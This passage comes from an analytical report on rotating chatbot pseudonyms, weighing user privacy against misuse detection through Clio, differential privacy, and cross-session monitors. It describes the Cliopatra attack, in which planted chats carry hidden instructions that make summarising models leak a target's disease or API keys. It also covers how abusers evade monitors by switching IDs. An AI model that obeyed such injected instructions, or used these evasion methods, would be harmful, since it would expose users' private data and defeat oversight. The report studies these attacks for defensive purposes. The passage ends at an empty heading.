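Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one user in 10,000 had returned, their method could still link about 9 percent of returning users, with nine in ten of its answers correct. The sample is too small for this estimate to count as a firm measurement.

For nine in ten answers to be right in that case, F has to be about one in a million or lower. The test included only about 5,000 people without a match, which is too few to establish a rate that low. A single false link among them would have cut the proportion of right answers to about 4 percent, so the estimate depends on there having been none. On a service that most people use every week, π is much higher and the problem hardly arises.

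The other figures have limits too, because none of the people in these tests was hiding. The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed the links for the test. The two halves of each Reddit history came from one account, whose owner had no reason to write differently in the second half. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that both test designs probably make people look easier to find than they usually are. The researchers also had far more text than most prompt logs contain.

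### Conversations with chatbots

According to figures collected by Pham and colleagues, the average WildChat user has seven conversations, and a typical conversation contains 45 words of the user's own, or roughly 300 words per person. Their figures for a large collection of Reddit posts are about 300 posts of similar length per person, or some 13,000 words.

With so little text, Pham and colleagues' software identified only about one in ten known WildChat users. Their linkage test comes closest to rotation because it treats each conversation as if it had its own pseudonym. It sorted conversations by author with moderate success. The software did better with longer conversations and worse when the known history was older, although in one case it linked two WildChat conversations five months apart among more than 40,000 candidates. More history did not always help, because it also added more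 people whom the software could confuse with one another.

Users could try to remove the clues before sending a prompt. Pham and colleagues tested a tool from the Open Anonymity Project that replaces names, employers and places with placeholders and evens out writing style. They also tested a program that rewrites every prompt in the same formal register. Neither changed the number of people the software identified by much, because a single conversation that keeps its clues is enough to identify someone. A stronger method, which replaced words at random, made the conversations unintelligible, but the software still identified 40 to 50 percent of the known programmers in SWE-Chat.

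A conversation can also draw more information out of a user than a search does. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a search for knee pain reveals little, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user may then explain when, where and during which sport.

Researchers tested whether their agent could identify the people behind 30 ChatGPT conversations, which came from a group of at most 12 people and had names, email addresses and file paths masked. It named one person, correctly. The agent started with a broad group of candidates based on a rough location and affiliation, then narrowed it using the person's role and research topic. Hints about publications left only a few people, and the agent identified the right one by matching events mentioned in the chats to dates in a public career history. For the other conversations, it could only partly narrow the candidates. One success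 in such a small group isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but the identification didn't depend on any single revealing detail.

Changing pseudonyms between sessions doesn't protect a user who can be identified from a single session. Anthropic published interviews in which its AI had asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work, with names and publication titles removed. Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research, and judged manually that it had named nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly. Ko and colleagues confirmed six identities in the same collection. Scientists who describe their own research are unusually easy to identify because they publish it, but people often describe their research to chatbots too, when they ask for help with unpublished papers.

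A service's rotation of pseudonyms also doesn't affect the advertising trackers on its web page. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that on eight of 13 chatbot platforms that leaked conversation titles or prompts to trackers, a single tracking company could connect the leaked text to the user's registration email.

### Timing when hardly anyone is online

Suppose a small service gives each user a new pseudonym for every session. One session ends at 2:10 a.m., and another begins two minutes later. If no other user is awake, an observer can link the two sessions without reading their contents, just as he can link a driver's old and new pseudonyms when the driver crosses a mix zone alone.

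If other people might be awake, an analyst has to compare the chance that the same person came back with the chance that someone else started the new session. Suppose users who stop have a 20 percent chance of returning within two minutes, and other people start an average of one session an hour at that time of night. Other people then start an average of 0.033 sessions in two minutes, so the odds that the new session belongs to the same person are 0.2 to 0.033, or 6 to 1. On a service where other people start 1,000 sessions a minute, the odds are 1 to 10,000.

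Timing and content reinforce each other. If both sessions are in Portuguese, and only one in 50 of the other users' sessions is, the observer can multiply the odds that they come from the same user by 50. The odds rise to 300 to 1 on the small service at night, which leaves little doubt, but are still only 1 to 200 on the large one.

Users of Railgun, a system for hiding cryptocurrency payments, have a similar problem. They deposit money in a shared pool and withdraw it later, so nobody can tell whose money it was. But *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026) notes that a withdrawal one minute after a deposit has only a handful of plausible sources, however many deposits the pool contains. Half of the users the researchers could identify had waited less than a day. Waiting longer would have protected them better, but chatbot users usually want an immediate answer.

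Over weeks, the times at which people do things form a pattern of their own. The best evidence comes from electricity meters, which report a household's consumption every half hour or so. Companies that share this data often give each household a new pseudonym every week. In *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning*, Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024) trained a neural network to match one week's records to another's. Among 5,139 households, it picked the right one 54.5 percent of the time from electricity use alone and 73.4 percent when it also had gas use, compared with 0.02 percent for a random guess. It did nearly as well, at 52.2 percent, on households it had not seen in training, so an attacker doesn't need to train it on the households he wants to follow.

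Crowd size mattered more here than in the Hacker News test. Among 67,000 households, the network's success rate with electricity alone fell to 29.2 percent. AI sessions should be harder to match than meter readings, because a half-hourly meter produces 336 readings a week, while many people open a chatbot only a few times. Someone who uses one throughout the working day leaves a fuller record. A night-shift worker may stand out after only a few sessions on a service whose other users keep office hours.

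A service or proxy can delete the times, or keep only the date as Google must. That prevents an observer from linking sessions by two-minute gaps or night shifts, but the number of users stays the same. If the same four people use a deployment on Tuesday and Wednesday, an observer who knows neither the times nor the content still has a 25 percent chance of matching any one pseudonym correctly. Several small services could pool their users by sending requests through one proxy. The beekeeping teacher would then be harder to identify by her use at two in the morning, but an observer who sees the prompts could still link her sessions because they are about bees.

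## Minimum group sizes and noise in aggregate monitoring

An analyst who never sees individual prompts can't link them by their content. A provider can therefore protect users by showing its staff only what groups of people ask about. Anthropic does this with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. If 3,000 people ask Claude for help with cover letters, Clio gives an analyst a description of the group and its size, but none of the letters.

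### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A small Claude model summarises what the user wanted from each conversation in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and sorts similar ones into clusters, often thousands of them.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
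4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster, compares them with similar summaries from outside it, and writes a title and a short description.
5. A model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that it could identify an individual, and 3 that it could narrow the search to a few thousand people. Clio removes anything below 3.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 in 2024.

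Anthropic has not published a general minimum for step 3, but it has given the one it used in a study of AI at work. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched a million conversations to about 20,000 job tasks and left out tasks with fewer than five accounts or 15 conversations. Anthropic also keeps the number of clusters secret, because an attacker could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

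To test Clio's privacy, Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated auditor on 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor had classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples correctly. But 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 clusters at 100 conversations each, the figure Anthropic assumes in its cost estimate. Finding no failures among 50 clusters is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 percent. The test also didn't include any attempts to make Clio reveal private information.

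In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through Clio. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each group received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from these results and identified nobody. However, they traced one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies.

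### When staff can trace a cluster to an account

Anthropic also runs Clio to look for misuse, and that version protects users much less. It has no minimum group size and no final audit, because either could hide accounts that safety staff are looking for. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link the results to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised people may see those results.

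When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the safety team can read conversations flagged for breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone because of a cluster. In one case, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the team investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and removed them. In some of the schemes Clio found, the wording varied so much that a search for matching text would miss them.

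When research with the more private version turns up a group that seems to be breaking the rules, Anthropic passes the aggregate data to its safety team. The team could then investigate, using the version that shows accounts to look for similar conversations.

### What a minimum group size hides

A provider might report a topic only if at least 50 users in its sample asked about it. This threshold would exclude only very unusual topics on a large service but nearly all topics on a small one.

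| Users in the sample | Share who must ask about the topic |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 25% |
| 40 | No topic can qualify |

Sampling makes the requirement stricter. If the provider analyses one conversation in 100, about 5,000 people have to raise a topic before 50 of them are likely to be in the sample. A provider could analyse many small deployments together to find their common uses, but then it would not learn what was happening in any particular deployment.

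The minimum hides the patient with the rare disease, but also the person who asks thirty questions over a month about growing a pathogen. If all thirty are in the sample, they still come from one account and would not meet even the five-account minimum that Handa and colleagues used. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Dropping the minimum helps only partly, because the clustering software handles unusual topics poorly and may put the questions in a large group about microbiology.

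A minimum group size can also fail to hide a small group. Suppose Clio sorts the 100 conversations in a cluster by user frustration and reports that 70 percent showed low frustration and 29 percent medium. It leaves out the high-frustration category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic, which gives this example, considers such an inference a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

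### Filling a group with planted chats

A group of 50 hides the patient only if the other 49 members are real people whose chats the observer doesn't already know. Chaum's mix, which collects a batch of messages before sending them on, has the same weakness. If it waits for 50 messages, an attacker can add 49 of his own to the one he wants to follow. He recognises his own messages as they leave, so the remaining one must be the target's. Researchers call this a flooding attack, or an n − 1 attack.

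In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) carried out a similar attack on a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person told the chatbot about. The attacker plants one fewer chat than the minimum group size, each resembling what the target probably wrote. If the target's chat joins them, the group reaches the minimum and Clio releases a description of it; otherwise, Clio discards the group.

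The attacker still has to get the disease into the description. A mix releases every message, so he only has to set aside his own to find the target's. Clio releases only a few sentences about the whole group, so the planted chats contain hidden instructions telling the models that write the summaries to include the disease. The attacker also has less control than he would over a mix. Someone who controls the network can hold back other people's messages until the mix contains only his and the target's, but an attacker targeting Clio cannot decide which cluster a chat will join.

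Annamalai and colleagues mixed invented medical chats into 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and attacked 100 targets, one at a time. The next table shows the results when the attacker named a disease only if a cluster description clearly revealed it.

| Models running Clio | Planted chats joined the target's | Attacker named a disease | Share of these answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
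| Qwen | 89% | 65% | 98% |
| Llama | 52% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 46% | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65 percent comes from running Clio on Qwen models. The rate was 17 percent with Claude, the model Anthropic uses for Clio and wrote its instructions for. When Clio ran on Claude, an attacker who used a language model to read the descriptions and guessed whenever he wasn't sure found the disease of 39 percent of targets. A language model that knew only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly for 22 percent.

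The attack worked much less often on larger datasets. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio ran on Claude, he named the disease of 26 percent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. A larger dataset has more clusters, so the planted chats are less likely to land in the target's cluster. Even among 100,000 conversations, every disease he named was correct.

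Clio's final audit did not stop the attack. Annamalai and colleagues gave the auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which they had correctly extracted a disease. It rejected none of them and gave the best possible score to more than half, partly because it classed age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone. But the combination of these details may fit only one person, like the traits of the beekeeping teacher.

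The attack can extract information other than diseases. In a smaller test, it recovered secret API keys from 56 of 100 invented programming chats. But in those chats the user asked the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to appear in the first summary.

### Could someone do this to Claude users?

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and said it was considering better filters for sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio. In the August 2026 appendix, Anthropic argues that planting conversations is possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward." It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so the attacker would not know when to plant his chats or which question the researchers were asking. His chats would also have to be picked in the random sample,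 form a large enough cluster, and get past an automated check and a human reviewer.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They add that Anthropic's own threat reports describe malicious actors who send Claude enormous numbers of messages. They also argue that the Imperial College test does not address their attack, because Anthropic's threat model assumes an outsider who works only from published results. They tested a version of the attack that disguises the cluster as an innocuous topic to get past a human reviewer. With Claude, it succeeded about as often as the undisguised version.

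Random sampling is Anthropic's best argument. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, the target's chat has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, however many chats the attacker plants. He would also have to plant about 50,000 chats to get 50 into the sample, though that may be feasible. If he plants too many, the model that writes the cluster's description may not read the target's chat, because it sees only a sample of the cluster. If the cluster contains the target's chat and 1,000 planted ones, and the model has room for 50 summaries, the chance that it reads the target's is about 5 percent.

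A small service doesn't have this protection. If its 200 users have five conversations each, it has 1,000 conversations to analyse, the same number as in the tests where the attack worked best. With so few, it would have little reason to take a sample. If it ran the analysis every week, the attacker would also know when to plant his chats.

### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about one person, even to someone who knows or controls everybody else's data. It usually works by adding random noise to the result.

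Suppose the small service publishes the number of users who asked about the patient's disease in a given week. Before publishing, it adds a random whole number to the count. Zero is the most likely value, and each step away from zero in either direction divides the probability by e^ε, where ε is a number the service chooses. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, and the noise is 0 with a probability of 46 percent, +1 with 17 percent and −1 with 17 percent.

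Suppose an attacker knows that nobody else asked about the disease, and he sees that the published number is 1. The chance of that number being published is 46 percent if the patient asked and 17 percent if she didn't. If he thought the two equally likely before, he is now 73 percent sure that she asked. No other published number would make him surer.

The formal definition compares two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one record. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

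Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit, and it is zero in the example above. Researchers call ε the privacy budget. A smaller budget means more privacy and more noise.

| Budget ε | Largest change in the attacker's odds | A 50% suspicion becomes at most | Typical error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 14 |
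| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 148 times | 99% | 0.1 |

Flooding doesn't defeat this protection. An attacker who adds 49 fake users knows the true count is 49 or 50, but the noise makes those as hard to tell apart as 0 and 1. Like a minimum group size, though, noise hides rare uses. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of three useless.

### What Urania loses

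*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Clio, built at Google, with a formal guarantee of differential privacy. It adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model then labels a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster with up to five keywords each, chosen from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword totals, and a second model writes a description of the cluster from the keywords with the highest totals. Because the second model receives only keywords, instructions hidden in a chat cannot reach it.

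Each noisy step uses part of the privacy budget, and the parts add up. In the least private test, the budgets were 10 for the clusters, 5 for the keyword totals, 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list, for a total of 17. In the worst case, that allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of about 24 million, although the actual leak may be far smaller. In the most private test, the total was 5, which still allows the odds to change by a factor of up to about 148.

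Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by an ordinary, Clio-like system also appeared in Urania's results. The score was 0.907 with no noise, 0.723 with a total budget of 17, and 0.078 with a budget of 5. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Lowering the total budget from 17 to 14 removed 11 percent of the descriptions but 36 percent of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which.

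The remaining descriptions were not obviously worse. Language models acting as judges preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons. But this is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the judges scored them separately on how well they summarised the conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. With a privacy budget of 25, 15 to 51 percent of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models. With a budget of 50, 58 to 100 percent were right. The figure for Clio in the same test was 100 percent. A budget of 25 formally guarantees almost no protection, so the noise protected people better in this test than the guarantee required.

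Google has continued to develop the method. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) presents Urania as a way to analyse what people write to Google's models without relying on a language model to remove every private detail. *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer method and compares five algorithms with strict guarantees, including Urania.

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately. If the patient has three conversations about her disease, her total privacy budget can be up to three times as large. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

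### One person, thirty users

To apply a minimum group size, a provider has to know which conversations come from the same person, and pseudonym rotation hides this. Someone who uses a service every day for 30 days under daily pseudonyms looks like 30 users. The next table shows how many such people would reach a minimum of 50 "users" in those 30 days.

| How often the pseudonym changes | Pseudonyms per person | People needed |
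|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 50 |
| Every ten days | 3 | 17 |
| Every day | 30 | 2 |
| Every session, with two sessions a day | 60 | 1 |

If pseudonyms change daily, two patients who ask about the same rare disease every day for 30 days would be counted as a group of 60. The provider would then release a description of a group that seems to exceed the minimum size but contains only two people. Rotation also makes flooding easier. If the service assigns a new pseudonym for every session, an attacker can create 49 "users" from one account in an evening.

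The provider could multiply the minimum by 30, to 1,500 daily pseudonyms. A group that size must include at least 50 people, since nobody can have more than 30 pseudonyms. But if most people ask about a topic only once, nearly 1,500 of them could do so without the topic appearing. Alternatively, the provider could analyse each day separately, since each person has only one pseudonym per day. A minimum of 50 pseudonyms would then guarantee at least 50 people, but they would all have to raise the topic on the same day, and few topics on a small service would qualify.

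A third option is to count accounts before replacing their identifiers. This gives the right number, but to count people over a month, the provider must keep a way to link their pseudonyms for that month. Anyone who obtained it during that time could follow individual users.

Rotation weakens differential privacy in a similar way. Suppose the service publishes a monthly count of the pseudonyms that asked about the disease, with a privacy budget of 0.1 per pseudonym. If the patient asks every day, she adds 30 to the count instead of 1. The typical error is only 14, so someone who knows that nobody else asks about the disease would probably notice. Her total budget is 30 × 0.1 = 3, which allows the attacker's odds to change by a factor of 20 instead of 1.1. If the budget were 1 per pseudonym, the factor could be as high as e^30, or about 10 trillion.

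Publishing a separate count every day has the same problem, because the budgets for separate results also add up. Thirty daily counts with a budget of 0.1 each can use a total of up to 3 for one person. In both cases, a user who asks about the disease on only one day gets the intended protection, and users who ask on more days get less. The service could limit everyone's total budget to 0.1 by dividing it among 30 pseudonyms, but the typical error in the monthly count would then be more than 400, twice the service's number of daily users.

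### Splitting a count between two servers

The patient's phone can link all her pseudonyms, so it could count her only once by sending the service a single report at the end of the month. An ordinary report would reveal to the service that she had asked about the disease. Private aggregation avoids this by splitting each report between two servers run by separate organisations.

Suppose her phone has to report a 1, meaning that she asked. It picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 37, and sends it to the first server. It sends 64 to the second, because 37 + 64 = 101, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. The phone of somebody who didn't ask reports a 0 in the same way, for example as 82 and 18. Each server receives a number that looks random and reveals nothing on its own. Each server then adds up the numbers it has received. If the servers add their two sums together and divide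 by 100, the remainder is the number of people who asked, as long as fewer than 100 did. Real systems use much larger numbers.

ISRG's *Detecting Privacy Harms in Digital Identity using Divvi Up* proposes private aggregation for digital identity wallets, the phone apps in which people will carry official documents. Each wallet would record which companies asked for which personal details, and regulators could see from the combined totals which companies ask for too much. The method relies on the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, a design from an internet standards group. ISRG, a nonprofit that runs one of the servers for such systems, says the method already works at scale. It adds that these systems cost more to run, and that the two organisations running the servers must not share what they receive.

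The total can still expose someone if only a few people contribute to it, or if an attacker submits most of the reports. The servers would therefore need a minimum group size, noise or both. They would also need a way to check that each hidden number is a 0 or a 1, because otherwise one phone could add 1,000 to the total.

Private aggregation has further limits for an AI service. Because the provider has to choose the categories in advance, private aggregation can count questions about a known danger but, unlike Clio, cannot discover an unexpected one. The provider still receives the prompts to answer them, so the patient gains nothing unless the provider deletes them or separates them from her identity.

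Aggregate monitoring also would not work well against misuse. In ISRG's proposal, people report on companies that may be mistreating them, so they have a reason to be truthful. A person who wants to grow a pathogen would have to let his own phone report on him, and he could turn the reports off or alter them. Even an accurate total of 30 dangerous questions would not show who asked them, so the provider would have no account to suspend.

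## What misuse detection loses when identifiers rotate

Rotating identifiers hardly affects a filter that reads one request at a time, but it can disable a rule that counts a user's requests over a month.

### One request, one session or many accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company handled between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project that would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The classifier needed only the request itself, so it would have blocked it under any pseudonym. Anthropic then investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude. Rotating pseudonyms could, however, have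 made that investigation harder.

Another user took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The draft included the hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The classifiers didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anyone who read the whole session could see the plan, as long as the pseudonym didn't change halfway through. A permanent account identifier would mostly have added confusion, because the account belonged to a reseller and more than a dozen unrelated customers were using it.

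Some misuse looks harmless even in a complete session. In April 2026, Anthropic found that the operator of more than 20 dating apps was using Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, whom the apps had promised human matches. Each chat read like ordinary role play, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange." Detecting an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 also required linking. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

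Rotation does less to hide fast misuse than slow misuse. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of illicit distillation, which means covertly collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train another model. At its peak, the alleged operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That averages up to about 860 a day per account, so even a pseudonym that lasted one day would have covered a lot of traffic. Someone who asks one question a day would be much harder to track, because each daily pseudonym would cover only one exchange.

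### Thirty requests in thirty days

Suppose someone sends one suspicious request a day for 30 days, and a rule flags any pseudonym that has sent five.

| How often the pseudonym changes | Requests under each pseudonym | When the rule first fires |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | Day 5 |
| Every week | 7 | Day 5 |
| Every three days | 3 | Never |
| Every day | 1 | Never |

Under weekly rotation the rule fires four times, though not for the last pseudonym, which has only two requests. With daily rotation it never fires. If the requests came at random instead, still averaging one a day, the chance of five falling on the same day at least once in the 30 days would be only about 10 percent.

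If the provider lowered the threshold to one, it would also flag innocent people, who sometimes send suspicious-looking requests. With 10 million innocent users each sending an average of 0.01 such requests a day, the rule would flag about 100,000 of them daily, along with the person the provider is looking for. At a minute per case, checking them would take more than 200 people working eight-hour days. A threshold of two would reduce the false alarms to about 500 a day, but it would miss the person who sends only one such request.

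With weekly pseudonyms and the original threshold of five, the rule would wrongly flag about one user every two months. This figure unrealistically assumes that innocent requests are spread at random over all users. If 1,000 users are scientists whose work leads them to send an average of one such request a day, the rule will flag about 830 of them every week. Linking a week of requests can separate people who keep asking from people who asked once, but it doesn't show why they keep asking.

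All of this assumes that whoever applies the rule sees only the pseudonyms. A provider that issues them and keeps the table linking them to accounts can count by account and lose nothing. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020), an early proposal for this sort of monitoring, treats billing as a natural place to start, since a provider that charges for each use already has to record its customers' transactions.

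Billing records are less useful when the customer is another company. If the small service with 200 users rotates its safety identifiers every day, OpenAI can still count the suspicious requests that arrive with the service's API key. At the rate above, the service's innocent users would send about 14 a week, and the person in the example would add seven. The innocent users alone would send 21 or more about one week in 20, so an analyst might be curious about that total but could not tell from it which user to suspect.

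### What linking adds in tests

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared detectors on 336 test cases, half of them attacks that spread a harmful task over several sessions. A detector that judged each session separately caught 45 percent of the attacks, while the paper's own detector, also called Magnet, caught 75 percent. Magnet uses lists of the components that experts think each kind of attack requires. It records which components the model supplied in each session, combines them by user ID, and raises an alarm when enough of a list is complete.

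The published scores imply that Magnet wrongly flagged six of the 168 harmless cases, compared with three for the session-by-session detector. At that rate, a service with 10 million innocent users would flag more than 350,000 of them, so a provider would need further checks before acting on an alarm. The study also covered only two kinds of attack, and Magnet can't detect a kind that no expert has listed. Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker keeps one user ID. If the ID changed with every session, Magnet couldn't combine evidence from different sessions.

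Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, make the same assumption. They kept each simulated user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30, and had a language model judge them together. They measured the chance that a detector rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scoring users instead of single prompts raised this chance from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one, which they had trained on this kind of attack.

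A detector can have all the linked records and still miss the pattern. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a language model every incoming message from all the sessions, in order. The share of attacks it caught was about half as large on a set rewritten to be detectable only across sessions as on an easier set. The detection rate of a judge that read one session at a time fell about as much. The only approach that held up kept a constantly updated selection of the 50 most telling messages. The benchmark has only 54 scenarios in each set and tested models from one company, but its results suggest that keeping a permanent identifier and a long log doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch such attacks.

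The monitor built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues works without identifying which requests come from the same user. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding and clusters it with similar requests from any account. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

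Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks hidden among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 66 percent of the attacks, while a monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55 percent. Both refused 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the first monitor caught 81 to 87 percent and the second caught 75 percent, at broadly similar rates of false alarms. The researchers report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. On a real service, harmful conversations are presumably much rarer than one in 100.

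These gains are worth having, but the studies used invented attackers and different measures, so they don't show how many real cases a provider would miss by rotating its identifiers.

### Does rotation favour abusers?

The patient with the rare disease has no reason to disguise her questions, so their content still links her pseudonyms. A person planning an attack knows that someone may be looking for him and can vary his subject and wording. If his identifier changes too, little is left to connect his requests. On this argument, rotating pseudonyms gives the patient almost no protection, and the service loses one of its best tools for detecting the attacker.

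Rotation protects most users better than the argument implies, because most users are not like the patient, as the low identification rate for WildChat users suggests. A new pseudonym does protect someone who asks for help with cover letters and pasta sauce, at least against an observer who has only the text.

It also assumes that abusers are good at varying what they write. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had six people attack their monitor for two months, in more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. The attackers tended to reuse variants of the same attack even after switching IDs, and the monitor flagged them more often as the related attempts accumulated. Abusers have practical reasons to repeat themselves. An attack that nearly worked is worth trying again with small changes, and a person who wants to grow a pathogen eventually has to ask about growing it.

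Large operations have even less room for variety, since software writes most of their requests. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's system put the same fixed instruction into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Text like that can connect thousands of accounts without any stable identifier. Clio also found its spam network through similar content. OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks that a check of single interactions can miss. A permanent identifier for each account would be of limited use against such coordination, because each of the operator's accounts would have a different one.

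Clustering by similar content is much less helpful against one patient person. Suppose he asks thirty questions about different steps of a long project, and each resembles something that thousands of biology students ask. Clustering will group each question with the students' questions. He differs from them in having asked all thirty, which can be detected only by linking his pseudonyms. The argument that rotation favours abusers therefore seems right for slow, varied misuse by a single user.

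Where similar content does replace identifiers as the way to link activity, ordinary users lose some privacy. A monitor that can link two variants of an attack sent under different pseudonyms can also link the patient's questions from Tuesday and Wednesday. Her questions should not trigger a review, but an employee who could search the clusters for her disease would find them.

Such searches also expose people other than their targets, as Anthropic's own investigations show. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In its distillation cases, it found other companies passing their users' requests to Claude. The requests included names, email addresses and other sensitive details of hundreds of people, few of whom are likely to have known Anthropic would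 receive them.

As a provider gets better at finding abusers by the content of their prompts, it has less need for permanent identifiers. But the same ability helps it recognize people whose prompts are rare, so rotation protects them less from the provider. Rotation would still limit what someone could learn from stolen records without comparable software, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* suggests that such software is no longer hard to get.

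### Bans that last

After a provider finds an abuser, it has to keep him out. In the example with weekly pseudonyms, suppose the provider blocks each pseudonym as soon as the rule fires. The person gets five answers, is blocked for two days, and starts again under a new pseudonym on day eight. Over the month he receives 22 of his 30 answers, compared with five under a permanent identifier.

Permanent accounts don't solve this problem completely. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described one failure in a letter to the Canadian government. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but the company found the killer's second account only after the killer's name became public. OpenAI promised to improve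 the system. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police to the killer's accounts, DW reported.

Better detection of returning users might have found the second account earlier, although nobody can say whether that would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had decided in June that the first account did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. Presumably, OpenAI could find the second account from a name because its users' accounts contain personal details. A provider that knew its users only by daily pseudonyms could not have done that, and its bans would all have expired when the pseudonyms changed at midnight.

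Organised groups return quickly too. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert research platform in May 2026, and the operator regained access within days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. This is re-identification, which pseudonyms are supposed to make difficult. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists attribution, where the evidence allows it, as a regular step before a ban.

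A provider can also make it harder for people to open new accounts. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or network address, which are harder to replace than a user ID. These checks work because they connect an account to something that lasts, so a provider that applied them to everybody would have a permanent identifier for the patient, even if it changed her pseudonym often.

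If a provider can't tell a service's users apart, it may have to act against the whole service. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, cites forum threads by developers who faced bans because of what their users had done. For the small service, such a ban would cut off 200 people because of one person's questions.

### Appeals

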